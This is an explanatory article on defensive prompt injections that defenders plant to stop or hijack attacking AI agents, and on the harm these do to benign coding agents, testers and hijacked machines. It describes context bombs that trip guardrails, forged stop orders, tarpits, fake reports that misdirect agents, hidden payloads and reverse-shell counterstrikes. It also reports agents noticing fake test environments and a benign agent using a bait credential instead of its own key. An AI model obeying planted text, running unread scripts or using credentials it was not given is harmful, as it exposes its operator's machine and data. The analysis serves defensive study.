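# Collateral harm from defensive prompt injections to benign agents and hijacked machines

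## AI agents, prompt injection and its use as a defence

A defensive prompt injection is text that the owner of a computer system plants there to disrupt any AI agent that breaks in. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to issue commands, read the results and act on them. Intruders now use such agents to carry out much of an attack. Some defenders have responded by exploiting a weakness of current language models, which can mistake text in a file or on a web page for an instruction. The planted text may stop the intruder's agent, keep it busy at its operator's expense, or lead it to run a command that gives the defender access to the machine it runs on.

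A defensive prompt injection works on any agent that reads it. Companies run their own agents to write code and trace faults. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report vulnerabilities, use much the same tools as criminals. An intruder may also work from someone else's computer without the owner's knowledge. Harm to these companies, testers or computer owners is collateral harm, and it ranges from a halted task to a compromised machine.

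### How an agent works

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an AI agent works in a loop until it reaches its objective or runs out of its allotted time or steps. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) divide each turn of the loop into three steps. First, the model plans its next action from its objective and what it has read so far. The surrounding software then carries out that action with a tool, such as a network scanner. Finally, the model analyses the result and adjusts its plan.

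In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, an agent A has an objective obj and at step t faces an environment env(t), which covers the machines and networks around it. Its action changes that environment:

A(obj, env(t), t) → env(t+1)

An attack of n steps applies this function n times, each time to the state left by the previous action, so a change in what the agent reads at one step can affect every later step. The attacker sets obj. The defender cannot influence obj or the choice of model, but does control the part of env on their own machines. Mantis, the defensive software that Pasquini and colleagues built, works by altering that part.

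When an attacking agent downloads a page from its target's web server, the page's text goes into the model's input, and the agent's next action depends on it. Pasquini and colleagues treat this exchange as a communication channel between the defender and the agent. An attacker can hardly close the channel, because an agent that ignored its target's responses could not attack anything.

### Prompt injection

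Once an agent has downloaded a web page, its model's input is a single run of text containing the operator's orders, a log of earlier commands and their output, and the page itself. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of this text, regardless of who wrote each part. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction or that otherwise changes its behaviour.

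In direct prompt injection, someone who wants to manipulate a model types text straight into it, for instance in a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, they have no access to the model, so they leave the text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in a database. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it as if it came from the recruiter. Defensive prompt injection is also indirect, because the defender leaves text on their own system for an agent to read.

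According to Pasquini and colleagues, many injections have two parts: an instruction in plain language and a phrase that pushes the model to follow it, such as a claim that its earlier orders no longer count.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a flaw known for nearly thirty years, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a badly built site runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never executes the text. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data.

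Researchers have tried to add a separation between instructions and data. They train models to rank instructions above text in the data that looks like an instruction, mark the data as data, and build detectors for injection attempts. David C regards these measures as an overlay on a technology that lacks the distinction, and is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly.

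The post recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security usage, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less damaging, mostly by using conventional software to restrict what the system can do. Under one of the post's rules, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading email from strangers would have no more power than a stranger.

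Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes this pessimism as the prevailing view among security researchers. It quotes one of them, Johann Rehberger, who says that once a system feeds untrusted data to a model, "the untrusted data influences the output". David C writes only that total prevention may never come. A model may resist most injections most of the time, but neither a defender facing an intruder nor the owner of a harmless agent can be sure whether a planted text will work.

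### Why defenders took it up

Malware authors were early to use prompt injection against AI tools. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the security firm Check Point on malware that carried a message telling any AI tool inspecting it that the file was harmless. Academic researchers were meanwhile working on defences against attacking agents, such as Mantis (2024). *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, describes 15 techniques against such agents, most of which need no prompt injection, and reports that they protected all 11 practice machines in its tests.

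The problem became more urgent in 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. On 1 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Agentic offensive frameworks are software that has AI agents carry out stages of an attack. Four days later, the FBI wrote in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that these campaigns had begun by October 2026. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI because an executive order prescribes the term, as Skinner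 (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

CISA and the NCSC agree that the agents bring speed and scale but no new techniques. The NCSC adds that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The case for planting hostile text is therefore that defenders have little time to respond after an alert, not that agents are invisible or unstoppable.

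Alerts of this kind often come from decoys. A decoy, or canary, is a fake service, file or credential that raises an alert when somebody touches it. A company might store the password to a nonexistent database among its real passwords. No employee needs it, so whoever reads it is probably an intruder. Starks (2026), in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*, describes CISA's first guidance on decoys, from September 2026, which recommends them to operators of critical infrastructure as a cheap way to catch somebody who has already got in. CISA calls planted data, such as fake records or credentials, honeytokens, and its definition includes the sentence "Any interaction strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity."

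That inference only alerts the defender. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), written for the decoy vendor Tracebit, reports how much time the defender then has. Tracebit ran ten leading models as attackers in a live environment on Amazon's cloud platform. The best model took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave the defender a head start of roughly eight minutes. These figures are a vendor's estimate of attack speed from its own test environment, but the FBI also describes attacks with AI as significantly faster than human ones.

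In those eight minutes, somebody has to notice the alert, understand it and cut off the intruder while the agent carries on. Tracebit did find that warning agents they might face deception made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. But the warning has to go into the agent's instructions, which the attacker writes, and the defender controls only the environment. One idea is therefore to put text inside the decoy that takes effect as soon as the agent reads it. Tracebit calls its version a context bomb, a short passage that triggers the model's own safety guardrails and so halts the agent.

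The FBI instead recommends that organisations save time by having their systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the result afterwards. These measures can also misfire, but they act on the defender's own accounts and machines, whereas a payload (the planted text together with the action it is meant to cause) acts on somebody else's agent.

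### The wrong reader

Suppose a company keeps its passwords in a cloud vault and adds a decoy entry with a plausible name, whose value is a defensive prompt injection. An intruder's agent gets in with a stolen key, lists the vault and reads every entry. The decoy's text goes into the model's input and the agent stops. The next day, a developer at the company asks a coding agent why the nightly backup keeps failing. The agent reads the vault's entries to check for an outdated password and stops at the same text, and the security team gets the same alert as the day before.

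Tracebit acknowledges this possibility, but argues that an intruder's agent is more likely to go through all the secrets, while an agent fixing a fault should need to read only one particular secret. It adds that a company can plant text that affects only models it does not use, because different models react to different subjects.

The strength of the first answer depends on how tidily coding agents work, and Tracebit's method gives some reason for doubt. To screen candidate texts cheaply, its researchers gave an agent routine maintenance tasks in a small simulated cloud account and let it come across the texts as it worked. Because they chose tasks that would lead the agent to the texts, the exercise doesn't measure how often this would happen in real offices, but it does show that an agent can reach a planted text while doing harmless work. The second answer fails whenever the intruder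 and the company use the same model, because a defence that spares the company's agents also spares the intruder's. This is plausible, since Tracebit cites a June 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic that attackers were using Anthropic's models through Claude Code, a coding agent that ordinary developers also use.

Defensive payloads that rely on guardrails work only against agents that have them, as Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense*. He expects more attackers to run models without guardrails. Businesses that buy their agents from the large AI companies get guardrails with the model. If Schneier is right, a growing share of the agents that these payloads stop will be harmless.

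Users of coding and browsing assistants are the most obvious group at risk from defensive prompt injections, and the group is growing. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from four other countries issued guidance on adopting AI agents carefully because organisations increasingly build them into critical systems. In this field, an agent such as a developer's assistant is called benign if its operator has no hostile purpose towards the system it is reading.

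Authorised testers are harder to tell from intruders, since they do the same things on purpose. The NCSC says that the frameworks now used in attacks began as tools for red teaming, which means simulating attacks with the target's agreement. A tool's label is weak evidence that it is authorised, because the FBI warns that attackers' tools may identify themselves with words like "authorized" and "security-scan". The FBI also advises organisations to test their own networks automatically, which would expose more benign agents to decoys. Tracebit instructed the agents in its experiment to act as red teamers, so it measured how its payloads affected agents that were acting as testers.

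Defensive injections can also harm the owners of hijacked intermediaries, which are machines, accounts or agents that belong to an uninvolved party and that an attacker uses. The FBI reports that attackers take over service accounts and access tokens, the credentials that programs rather than people use, because these blend into normal business. Internet addresses are also an unreliable way to identify an attacker, since a cloud provider may reassign an attacker's address to a harmless service. If an intruder's agent runs on a hijacked machine, a payload that makes the agent open a connection to the defender opens up the victim's machine.

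Pasquini and colleagues model a cyberattack as a game between an attacker and a defender, which leaves out all of these people. They assume that anyone who exploits a decoy's deliberate weakness means harm. That assumption held in their experiments, which ran in isolated environments, but it can fail on a live network, where a payload can then do more harm than a false alert. If Tuesday's decoy had carried no payload, the security team would have spent some time on the logs. The payload also cut off the developer's work, and if it had contained an instruction to open a connection, it could have exposed the developer's laptop before anyone had looked at the alert.

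## What defensive payloads do to the agent that reads them

The harm a planted text does to a developer, a tester or the owner of a hijacked machine depends mostly on what it makes the agent do. From mildest to worst, payloads can halt an agent, waste time and money, misdirect the agent, or make it run a harmful command. This ranking is based on how much of the harm the agent's operator can undo and how soon the operator is likely to notice it. A developer sees at once that an agent has stopped and can start another. If the agent has connected to a stranger's server, the developer may not notice, and nobody can undo the copying of any files the stranger has taken.

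The ranking is inferred from experiments designed to test how well payloads defeat attacking agents. Researchers usually tested payloads they had built themselves, and most of the recent figures come from Tracebit, which sells decoys that can carry such payloads. The results still matter for harmless agents because those agents would read the same text.

### Halting the agent

Commercial models usually have two layers of protection, as Alessandro Brucato explains in Tracebit's September 2026 post *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The company that hosts the model can also run classifiers, separate programs that check incoming and outgoing text and can block it or end the conversation. Tracebit wrote its original context bombs to trigger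 the host's classifiers.

To stop an agent, the planted text needs a subject that the model's guardrails treat as unsafe. Tracebit largely avoided hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown that it will carry out an attack. The researchers also wanted material that they could accept having in their own systems. References to dangerous biology stopped Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. References in Chinese to topics that are politically sensitive in China often stopped Chinese models that the researchers reached through Chinese providers.

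A passage that stops a model in a fresh chat, where it makes up most of a short prompt, mostly fails in the middle of an attack. By the time an attacking agent finds the decoy, it has usually accumulated tens of thousands of tokens of commands and results, so a planted text of 50 tokens might be one part in 800 of what the model reads. A longer text would make up a larger share, but it has to fit in the places where an intruder's agent looks, such as a secrets store, a database column or a DNS record (an entry in the internet's address directory).

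Tracebit's researchers tried many short candidates in their simulated maintenance tasks and discarded most of them. Wrapping the subject in ordinary prompt injection often helped, such as an urgent warning addressed to AI assistants or stray punctuation that looks like the start of a new block of instructions. The texts they kept had presumably stopped an agent with no hostile task. Tracebit gives no rate for this, but it is the closest its experiments come to observing collateral harm directly.

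The researchers then used the best texts in the main test, which Tracebit published in July 2026. They built an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, with about 300 resources that resembled a company's live systems, and left misconfigurations that opened ten attack paths. They gave each agent a low-privileged user's access keys and told it to act as a red teamer, explore everything, do nothing destructive and stay stealthy where possible. Some runs took place in a clean account and others in an identical account with one extra secret, a decoy whose value was a context bomb.

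Over 152 runs with five models, the share that reached administrator access fell from 57% to 5%, and the share that completed any attack path fell from 91% to 15%. Full compromise, meaning administrator access plus a lasting foothold, fell from 36% to 1%. For individual models, the researchers highlighted whichever outcome showed the effect:

| Model | Subject of the planted text | Outcome | Clean account | With context bomb |
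|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Dangerous biology | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dangerous biology | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Chinese politics | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Chinese politics | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Chinese politics | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

If the runs divide evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition. The effect is far too large to be chance, but zero successes in 15 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 20%. Some agents also completed a less serious action before reading the secret. Those that attempted the most serious outcomes nearly always explored widely enough to find it.

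Tracebit could run Opus 4.8 as an attacker only because it had an exemption from Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity work. The exemption did not protect the agent from a text about biology, so a penetration tester with the same exemption would presumably lose the agent in the same way.

A halt usually does little lasting damage. The planted text stays in the log that the surrounding software passes back to the model at each step, so telling the agent to carry on will probably fail, but a new session that avoids the decoy is unaffected. The operator loses the session and whatever the agent had half done. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could do more damage than any tarpit, so the ranking holds for typical tasks but not all.

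Finding out why an agent stopped may take longer than restarting it. A passage about dangerous biology may well alarm staff who come across it in their own password store, so Tracebit tried rewriting the texts in base64, a standard encoding that makes them look like a meaningless run of characters. In early tests, models that readily recognise base64 decoded the text and reacted to it in about 90% of cases. A developer looking for the cause would see only the encoded characters.

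#### A halt that needs no guardrail

Schneier's objection that context bombs work only on models with guardrails also applies to some unmodified models. Tracebit's original texts failed to stop Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter. They also failed on a version that the group Blackfrost AI had "abliterated", meaning that its weights were edited to make it refuse less often. Blackfrost's version has a built-in instruction never to refuse its operator. Because the texts failed on the ordinary Qwen too, Brucato does not attribute their failure to abliteration.

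For these models, Tracebit wrote a different kind of payload. It forges an instruction telling the agent to stop, so it doesn't rely on a safety mechanism. In initial tests it stopped both versions. The same post reports 82 attack runs, but those measured how well the models attack, not how well the payload works. The original Qwen reached administrator access in 20.5% of runs and the abliterated builds in 2.3%, which is consistent with 8 of 39 runs and 1 of 43. The abliterated builds also took more than twice as long to reach their first critical action. Brucato warns that the setups differed in other ways, so the gap may have causes besides the missing refusals.

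The forged instruction stops a harmless agent's session, just as a context bomb does. It may affect more harmless agents, though, because a company can't spare its own agents by choosing a forbidden subject that won't stop them, as it could with a context bomb.

### Wasting time and money

A tarpit keeps the agent working for as long as possible instead of halting it. Pasquini and colleagues built one into Mantis in 2024, and they use the same mechanism to deliver their counterstrike.

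Mantis starts with a decoy service that runs beside the real ones. Pasquini and colleagues tested a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page with a visible database error, which hints that SQL injection will work. Both faults are common in published hacking exercises, so a language model that has learned from those exercises tends to try them first. The researchers could make the decoy more attractive by adding a hidden claim of vulnerability to the decoy's banner, the line that gives the service's name and version.

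When an agent exploits the fault, the decoy sends a signal, which the researchers call an activation event, to a second component, the injection manager. The manager composes a payload, and the decoy puts it in its next reply. Waiting for the exploit is supposed to establish that the reader is hostile. It also makes the payload more effective, because agents proved easier to manipulate once they had made some progress. The most effective wording built on that progress by telling the agent that it had nearly succeeded and had one more step to take. Telling it to forget its earlier orders worked less well.

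Mantis hides the payload from people by using formatting codes that make text invisible in a terminal and comment tags that browsers do not display. Pasquini and colleagues did this partly so that a bystander who stumbles on the decoy sees nothing odd. But it also hides the payload from a person supervising an agent, who sees an ordinary login message while the model reads an instruction.

In tarpit mode, the payload sends the agent to another file server and tells it that the data it needs is somewhere inside. Each time the agent opens a directory, the server generates new subdirectories with names that suggest backups or credentials, and repeats the instruction, so the agent can never reach the end of the tree. To raise the cost of running the agent, the server can also list thousands of directories at once, which fills the model's input with tokens that the model provider charges for.

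#### How well Mantis worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents, the only ones they could find with public code, running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three "very easy" practice machines from Hack The Box, a penetration testing training site. Easy machines are a demanding test of the decoy because their real flaws also draw the agent's attention. On two more difficult machines, the best agent failed all five attempts even without Mantis, so its failure with Mantis would have been little evidence that the defense worked.

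Each setup ran ten times, and the agent had 30 rounds per attack. An attacker won by capturing a secret string from the machine. Mantis won only if the attacker failed and the sabotage worked. Without any defence, the best agent captured the string in at least nine of ten attempts on every machine. With Mantis running, attackers succeeded in under 3% of runs, and the sabotage worked in about 95%.

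The tarpit counted as successful if the agent was still inside when its rounds ran out, which happened in 143 of 150 runs with the file-server decoy. The researchers never saw an agent turn back once it had entered, and they write that agents would go on indefinitely. That claim extrapolates from runs of at most 30 rounds, but it is plausible for those models.

They also measured how much the agent cost to run over ten rounds in the tarpit. The cost rose with the number of directories, and how steeply it rose depended on the software around the model. An agent that pasted its recent results back into every prompt cost the most, and one that cut off long inputs cost the least. The operator of a harmless agent would face the same difference in cost.

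All of these models are long obsolete. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of attacking agents into four phases: models that only wrote advice for a human to carry out, agents with tools, teams of agents, and models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The best agent in the Mantis tests was an automated version of PentestGPT, which began in the first phase. The Mantis results show that the mechanism can work, but they are poor evidence of how often it would work on an agent in late 2026.

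#### Nine traps against newer models

Tracebit's more recent *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) tested nine context bombs, individually and all together, on seven models, including OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Opus, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, and GPT-5.6 Cyber. By then the company had widened the term "context bomb" to cover deceptive traps as well as texts that set off guardrails.

Several of the traps only create work for the agent. Staged encryption draws it into real code-breaking, and another trap offers a slow recovery service that makes it wait and retry. GLM 5.3, caught in a trap called HTTP parser pressure, wrote "The treadmill *MUST* end somewhere." Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes a decoy interface that gave GLM 825 pages made of the same six fragments.

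Every agent started with a low-privileged AWS identity, the same investigation task and a two-hour limit. Nine objectives covered accessing protected data, running code and gaining privileges, and the researchers counted how many each agent completed. They compared 773 runs, about ten for each model in each condition. The baseline account already contained ordinary decoys, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding the traps. The July comparison could not do this because its baseline account was empty.

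With all nine traps in place, the average number of objectives completed per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports this as a cut in attack success of up to 91%. The share of runs that completed at least one objective fell slightly less, from 70 of 71 baseline runs to 13 of 70 runs with the traps. Four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) went from 39 successes in 40 runs to none. Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

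Tracebit's October figures exclude runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the provider or a technical failure, so these runs don't count as successes for the defence. In July, stopping the agent in that way was the whole aim. The two sets of results therefore measure different effects and shouldn't be added together.

Such tests are hard to run reliably. In a November 2026 post on its methods, Tracebit admits that agents had noticed that its AWS environment was fake, found footholds left by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring software missed. It now starts every run in a blank environment and gives each model its own control. In runs without deception, an agent fully compromises the environment in roughly 15 to 20 minutes.

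#### The bill for a harmless agent

The traps raised spending on the model per run to between 1.6 and 3.9 times its level without them, and running time to between 2.8 and 8.9 times. Tracebit saw the largest increases with Astra, whose average run went from 9 minutes to 81 and from $5.55 to $21.77. The most quoted cost figure is that the traps made each completed objective 23 times as expensive, at $31.10 instead of $1.33. A harmless agent's operator would not see a rise of that size, because the figure divides total spending by completed objectives and so climbs steeply when the agents complete fewer of them.

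An extra $16 is a small cost, but it came from runs with a two-hour limit. An agent that works overnight without a spending cap could cost much more, and teams often run many agents in parallel. If an attacker runs the agent on a stolen account, the bill may go to an uninvolved company.

That makes a tarpit worse than a halt for most users, and the delay before anyone notices adds to the harm. A stopped agent is easier to notice than one in a tarpit, which appears to be working hard. With staged encryption as the only trap, for example, GLM still reached an objective in all ten of its runs, but took 31 minutes on average to reach the first one instead of 4. Someone waiting for the result would have had little reason to think anything was wrong.

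### Misdirecting the agent

Other traps give the agent false information that leads it to the wrong conclusion. The clearest case in Tracebit's October study was a planted, fake penetration-test report that described real targets as canaries. Some agents believed it and stopped early, although they could have broken into the targets. With this document alone, the number of runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 across GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, almost as large an effect as that of all nine traps together.

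Tracebit acknowledges that Astra, by contrast, reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it, but doesn't explain why. Astra may have used the report's list of real targets while doubting what the report said about them.

This payload contains no command and nothing that a guardrail would catch. It may not look like a prompt injection, because the agent responds as a careful person would to a document that marks certain systems as traps. A colleague who opened the document would also be misled unless warned.

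Suppose a company hires an agent to find its vulnerabilities. The agent reads the fake report, avoids the systems marked as canaries, and reports nothing about them. The client receives a clean result and leaves the flaws open. In the experiment, that outcome counted as a success for the defence. A maintenance agent could make a similar mistake by leaving a live database out of a backup because a document labelled the database a decoy.

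In both cases the agent finishes normally, the bill looks ordinary, and the error ends up in a report or configuration that other people rely on. They can correct it once they know about it, which may be months later, but that won't help if a real attacker has already found the neglected flaw. The agent's operator bears only part of the harm, and the rest falls on whoever trusted the result.

One of the nine techniques, which Tracebit calls grandstanding, tries to persuade the agent to reveal what access it has and what it intends to do. This is useful intelligence when the agent is an intruder's, but a harmless agent that answered would disclose its operator's permissions and plans to whoever reads the decoy's log. This hardly matters if the reader is a colleague on the security team. It matters more if the agent belongs to an outside contractor or a customer, because another company would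 then have the information, and changing passwords afterwards would not undo that.

All of these traps work only if the agent finds them, and attacking agents seem to do so reliably. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, from November 2026, reports 59 attack runs in AWS with ARTEX, an agentic attack framework that others are already modifying. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. How often harmless agents touch a decoy depends on the trigger condition and on where the defender puts the decoy.

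### Making the agent run a harmful command

A counterstrike uses the agent's own tools against the machine it runs on. In Mantis, it begins as the tarpit does, with a decoy, an activation event and a hidden payload in the decoy's reply. Here the payload is an instruction to run a command that will supposedly complete the agent's attack. The command opens a reverse shell, an outgoing connection through which the person at the other end can type commands on the agent's machine. Because the agent's machine starts the connection, a firewall that blocks incoming traffic does not stop it.

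A payload that spelled out such a command proved unreliable, because models can easily recognise it as malicious and refuse. Pasquini and colleagues got better results by having the agent download a script from the defender's machine and run it without reading it. They point out that the script could contain anything. A defender who can open a connection this way could also delete files.

Mantis then waits for the connection. When one arrives, Mantis runs a test command to check that the shell works and, if it does, treats the operation as complete. A human defender or an automated system can take over. Pasquini and colleagues suggest gathering intelligence about the attacker, seizing the machine, or using it to enter the attacker's network. The test command doesn't identify who owns the machine at the other end.

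The counterstrike was the more reliable of Mantis's two payloads. With the file-server decoy, it worked in 148 of 150 runs, against 143 for the tarpit, because the agent has to obey only once. Agents typically opened the connection after about four rounds with that decoy, so a human supervisor would have had very little time to step in. The web-page decoy did somewhat worse because agents sometimes got the SQL injection wrong, gave up and moved on to the real service without receiving the payload.

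Later work confirms that the machine running the agent can belong to a legitimate tester. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested injections planted for AI-powered security tools to read while they scanned a target. All 14 variants succeeded, and the attack could give whoever controlled the target a shell on the tester's own infrastructure. The study treated the people planting the text as attackers, but the tester's machine would be just as exposed to a defender.

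Newer models may be harder to fool, since the results for Astra suggest that the most capable ones recognize some deceptions. But a counterstrike can succeed if a single command gets through, whereas a tarpit has to keep the agent engaged over many rounds.

Attackers are also likely to take better precautions than ordinary users. Pasquini and colleagues concede that a careful attacker can confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a defender who took control would find nothing worth taking. A developer who runs a coding assistant on a work laptop may not take this precaution, and the laptop may hold customer data, saved passwords and access to the company network. If so, a counterstrike would do more damage to an ordinary user than to a competent criminal.

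The harm falls on the machine's owner, who may have nothing to do with whoever was running the agent. Closing the connection ends the access but doesn't undo anything done through it. The owner has to assume that a stranger has read everything on the machine, replace every credential stored there, and probably rebuild it. An owner who never finds out can't do any of this. The defender has also entered someone else's computer without permission, and the researchers cite legal and ethical concerns as a reason to prefer the tarpit.

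The table lists what each kind of payload would do to a benign agent. The halted maintenance agents and the testers' compromised machines were observed in experiments. The other effects are inferred from tests on attacking agents.

| Payload | Effect on a benign agent | Who bears it | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (text that sets off guardrails, or a forged order to stop) | The session ends and the task stays unfinished | The agent's operator | Mostly reversible with a new session; half-made changes need repair |
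| Waste (tarpits, endless pages, code-breaking) | The agent runs for longer and costs more, while appearing to work normally | Whoever pays for the model | The operator can stop it, but cannot recover the time and money |
| Misdirection (false reports, requests to disclose access) | The agent skips real systems, reports false results or reveals its permissions | The operator and anyone who relies on the result | Errors are correctable once somebody notices; disclosure is permanent |
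| Counterstrike (a command that gives the defender access) | The machine it runs on is open to the defender | The machine's owner, who may be a third party | Closing the connection does not undo copying or damage; the owner must replace credentials and probably rebuild |

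## How a defender decides who receives a payload

A payload affects a developer's agent much as it affects an intruder's, so a defender who wants to spare the developer has to control who reads it. Careful wording helps little. Tracebit screened its July context bombs on agents doing routine maintenance, which means it kept the texts that were best at stopping harmless work. The main control is the trigger condition, which is what a reader must do to receive the payload. Some defenders show the text to anyone who scans the network, and others withhold it until a visitor breaks into a decoy.

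### Text for anyone who scans, connects or reads

The least restrictive option is to send the payload to everyone who connects. Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, put it in the banner of a fake SSH server, the line of text that a remote-login service sends to whoever contacts it. Nmap, a popular network scanner, collects these banners whenever its user asks it to identify the software on a machine, so an agent can receive the payload without trying to log in. Heckel also experimented with a fake Telnet service and a file server that allowed anonymous logins, but chose the banner so that the payload would arrive as early in the attack as possible, for the most disruption with the least risk and use of resources for the defender.

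That reasoning leaves out the risk to other agents that read the banner. Companies scan their own networks to keep track of their machines, and an agent doing this job would read the banner too. Reading Heckel's payload would not be enough to harm it. The banner claimed that the server had a vulnerability and pointed to an exploit script on another machine, which the defender also controlled. The agent had to download and run the script, which then opened the agent's own machine to a remote login. An agent that only records version numbers has no reason to do that, although a penetration tester's agent might. A context bomb in the same banner could stop every agent that read the scan results, because it needs no second step.

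The tool released with *Cloak, Honey, Trap* automatically inserts traps and honeytokens into network assets. If those assets are real systems in daily use, their users' agents will read the traps too.

A slightly stricter condition requires the agent to connect to a decoy service. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes Agent Provocateur, a decoy web server that offers to help any agent that contacts it, then questions the agent about its plans and username. In some of Thinkst's examples, a fake enrolment step led the agent to download and run code that gave the defender access to its machine. To attract more agents, Thinkst suggests leaving a text file about the service on an open file share or the company wiki, since agents that find the file tend to investigate. In tests by Thinkst, which sells the decoy, attacking agents touched the decoys 100% of the time. But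 harmless assistants also search wikis for answers about company systems, and they may well try a helpful-sounding service they find there.

Another Thinkst decoy lets the defender adjust for this. It is a fake entry in the settings that list an agent's tool servers, which many agents reach through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The defender chooses whether the decoy raises an alert as soon as an agent connects or only when the agent calls one of the server's tools. Thinkst (2026) recommends that companies alert on connection if they don't use MCP and on a tool call if they do. Agents often connect to every server in their settings when they start, so a connection is weak evidence at a company that uses MCP.

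Tracebit's original context bombs go to whoever reads a decoy secret. On AWS, an agent can list the names of an account's secrets without seeing their values, each of which it has to request separately. Only a request for the decoy's value delivers the payload. An agent that lists the secrets and requests only the one it needs won't receive the payload, unless it mistakes the decoy for that secret because their names are similar.

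### Does exploiting a decoy show malice?

Mantis sets a stricter condition, because its decoys send the payload only after a visitor exploits a deliberately planted fault. Pasquini and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that anyone who does this means harm, but how reasonable that is depends on the fault.

Receiving the payload from the fake login page is strong evidence that the visitor is attacking it. The visitor has to type database commands into the form so that it lets them in without a password, or use a tool that extracts the contents of the database, and nobody does either by accident. A surname with an apostrophe can cause an error on a badly built page, but it won't log anyone in. The page displays a database error from the start, so a developer's agent might test the form to diagnose the error, but breaking in would go well beyond that. The exploit doesn't show whether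 somebody hired the visitor to attack the page.

The inference is weak for the fake file server, which delivers the payload as soon as a visitor logs in with the username "anonymous". Pasquini and colleagues treat anonymous access as a misconfiguration, which it often is in hacking exercises. On the wider internet, it is an old convention for publishing files that universities and software projects used for decades. A visitor can't tell from outside whether the owner allowed anonymous logins on purpose. An agent looking for an old driver or a public dataset could log in without bypassing anything, and the decoy would treat it as an intruder. If the payload fails at login, the server sends another when the visitor lists or downloads files, as a legitimate anonymous user would do next.

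The file server has the higher success rate because a one-word login is easier to get right than a SQL injection. A defender who compares only success rates would therefore choose the file server, even though it is worse at separating attackers from everyone else.

Mantis can add a hidden claim of vulnerability to a decoy's banner, which an agent reads before any exploit takes place. For both decoys, this weakens the inference that an agent attempting an exploit is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues remark that the claim may not count as prompt injection, since they don't intend the agent to carry it out as an order. It does count under the broader definition, because they plant it to change the agent's behaviour. An agent may test for SQL injection only because the hidden line mentioned it, in which case the defender's own text helped cause the act that the defender takes as proof of hostility.

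Mantis hides its payloads from honest human visitors, but honest agents read the raw text and get no such protection.

### Waiting for more evidence

A defender can wait for stronger evidence of an attack than a login. For *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock service with synthetic records and a debug page that returned a fake key. Reading the key had no effect, but when a client presented it, a gateway blocked that client for 15 minutes. The decoys contained no prompt injection, though a defender could attach a payload to the same trigger.

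Ghifiardi also ran a legitimate agent alongside a group of attacking ones. In one run, this agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debug page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. A person who did the same would look guilty, since they would know the second key wasn't theirs. The agent ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, which seems simply to have picked the credential that looked more useful.

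This happened in one of three runs in which language models drove the agents. In another, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone, and in the third it ran out of time. Three runs can't establish a rate, and larger models may behave better, but the episode shows that even using a stolen-looking key doesn't prove hostile intent. Ghifiardi advises treating such use as a strong but inconclusive signal and keeping the response limited and reversible.

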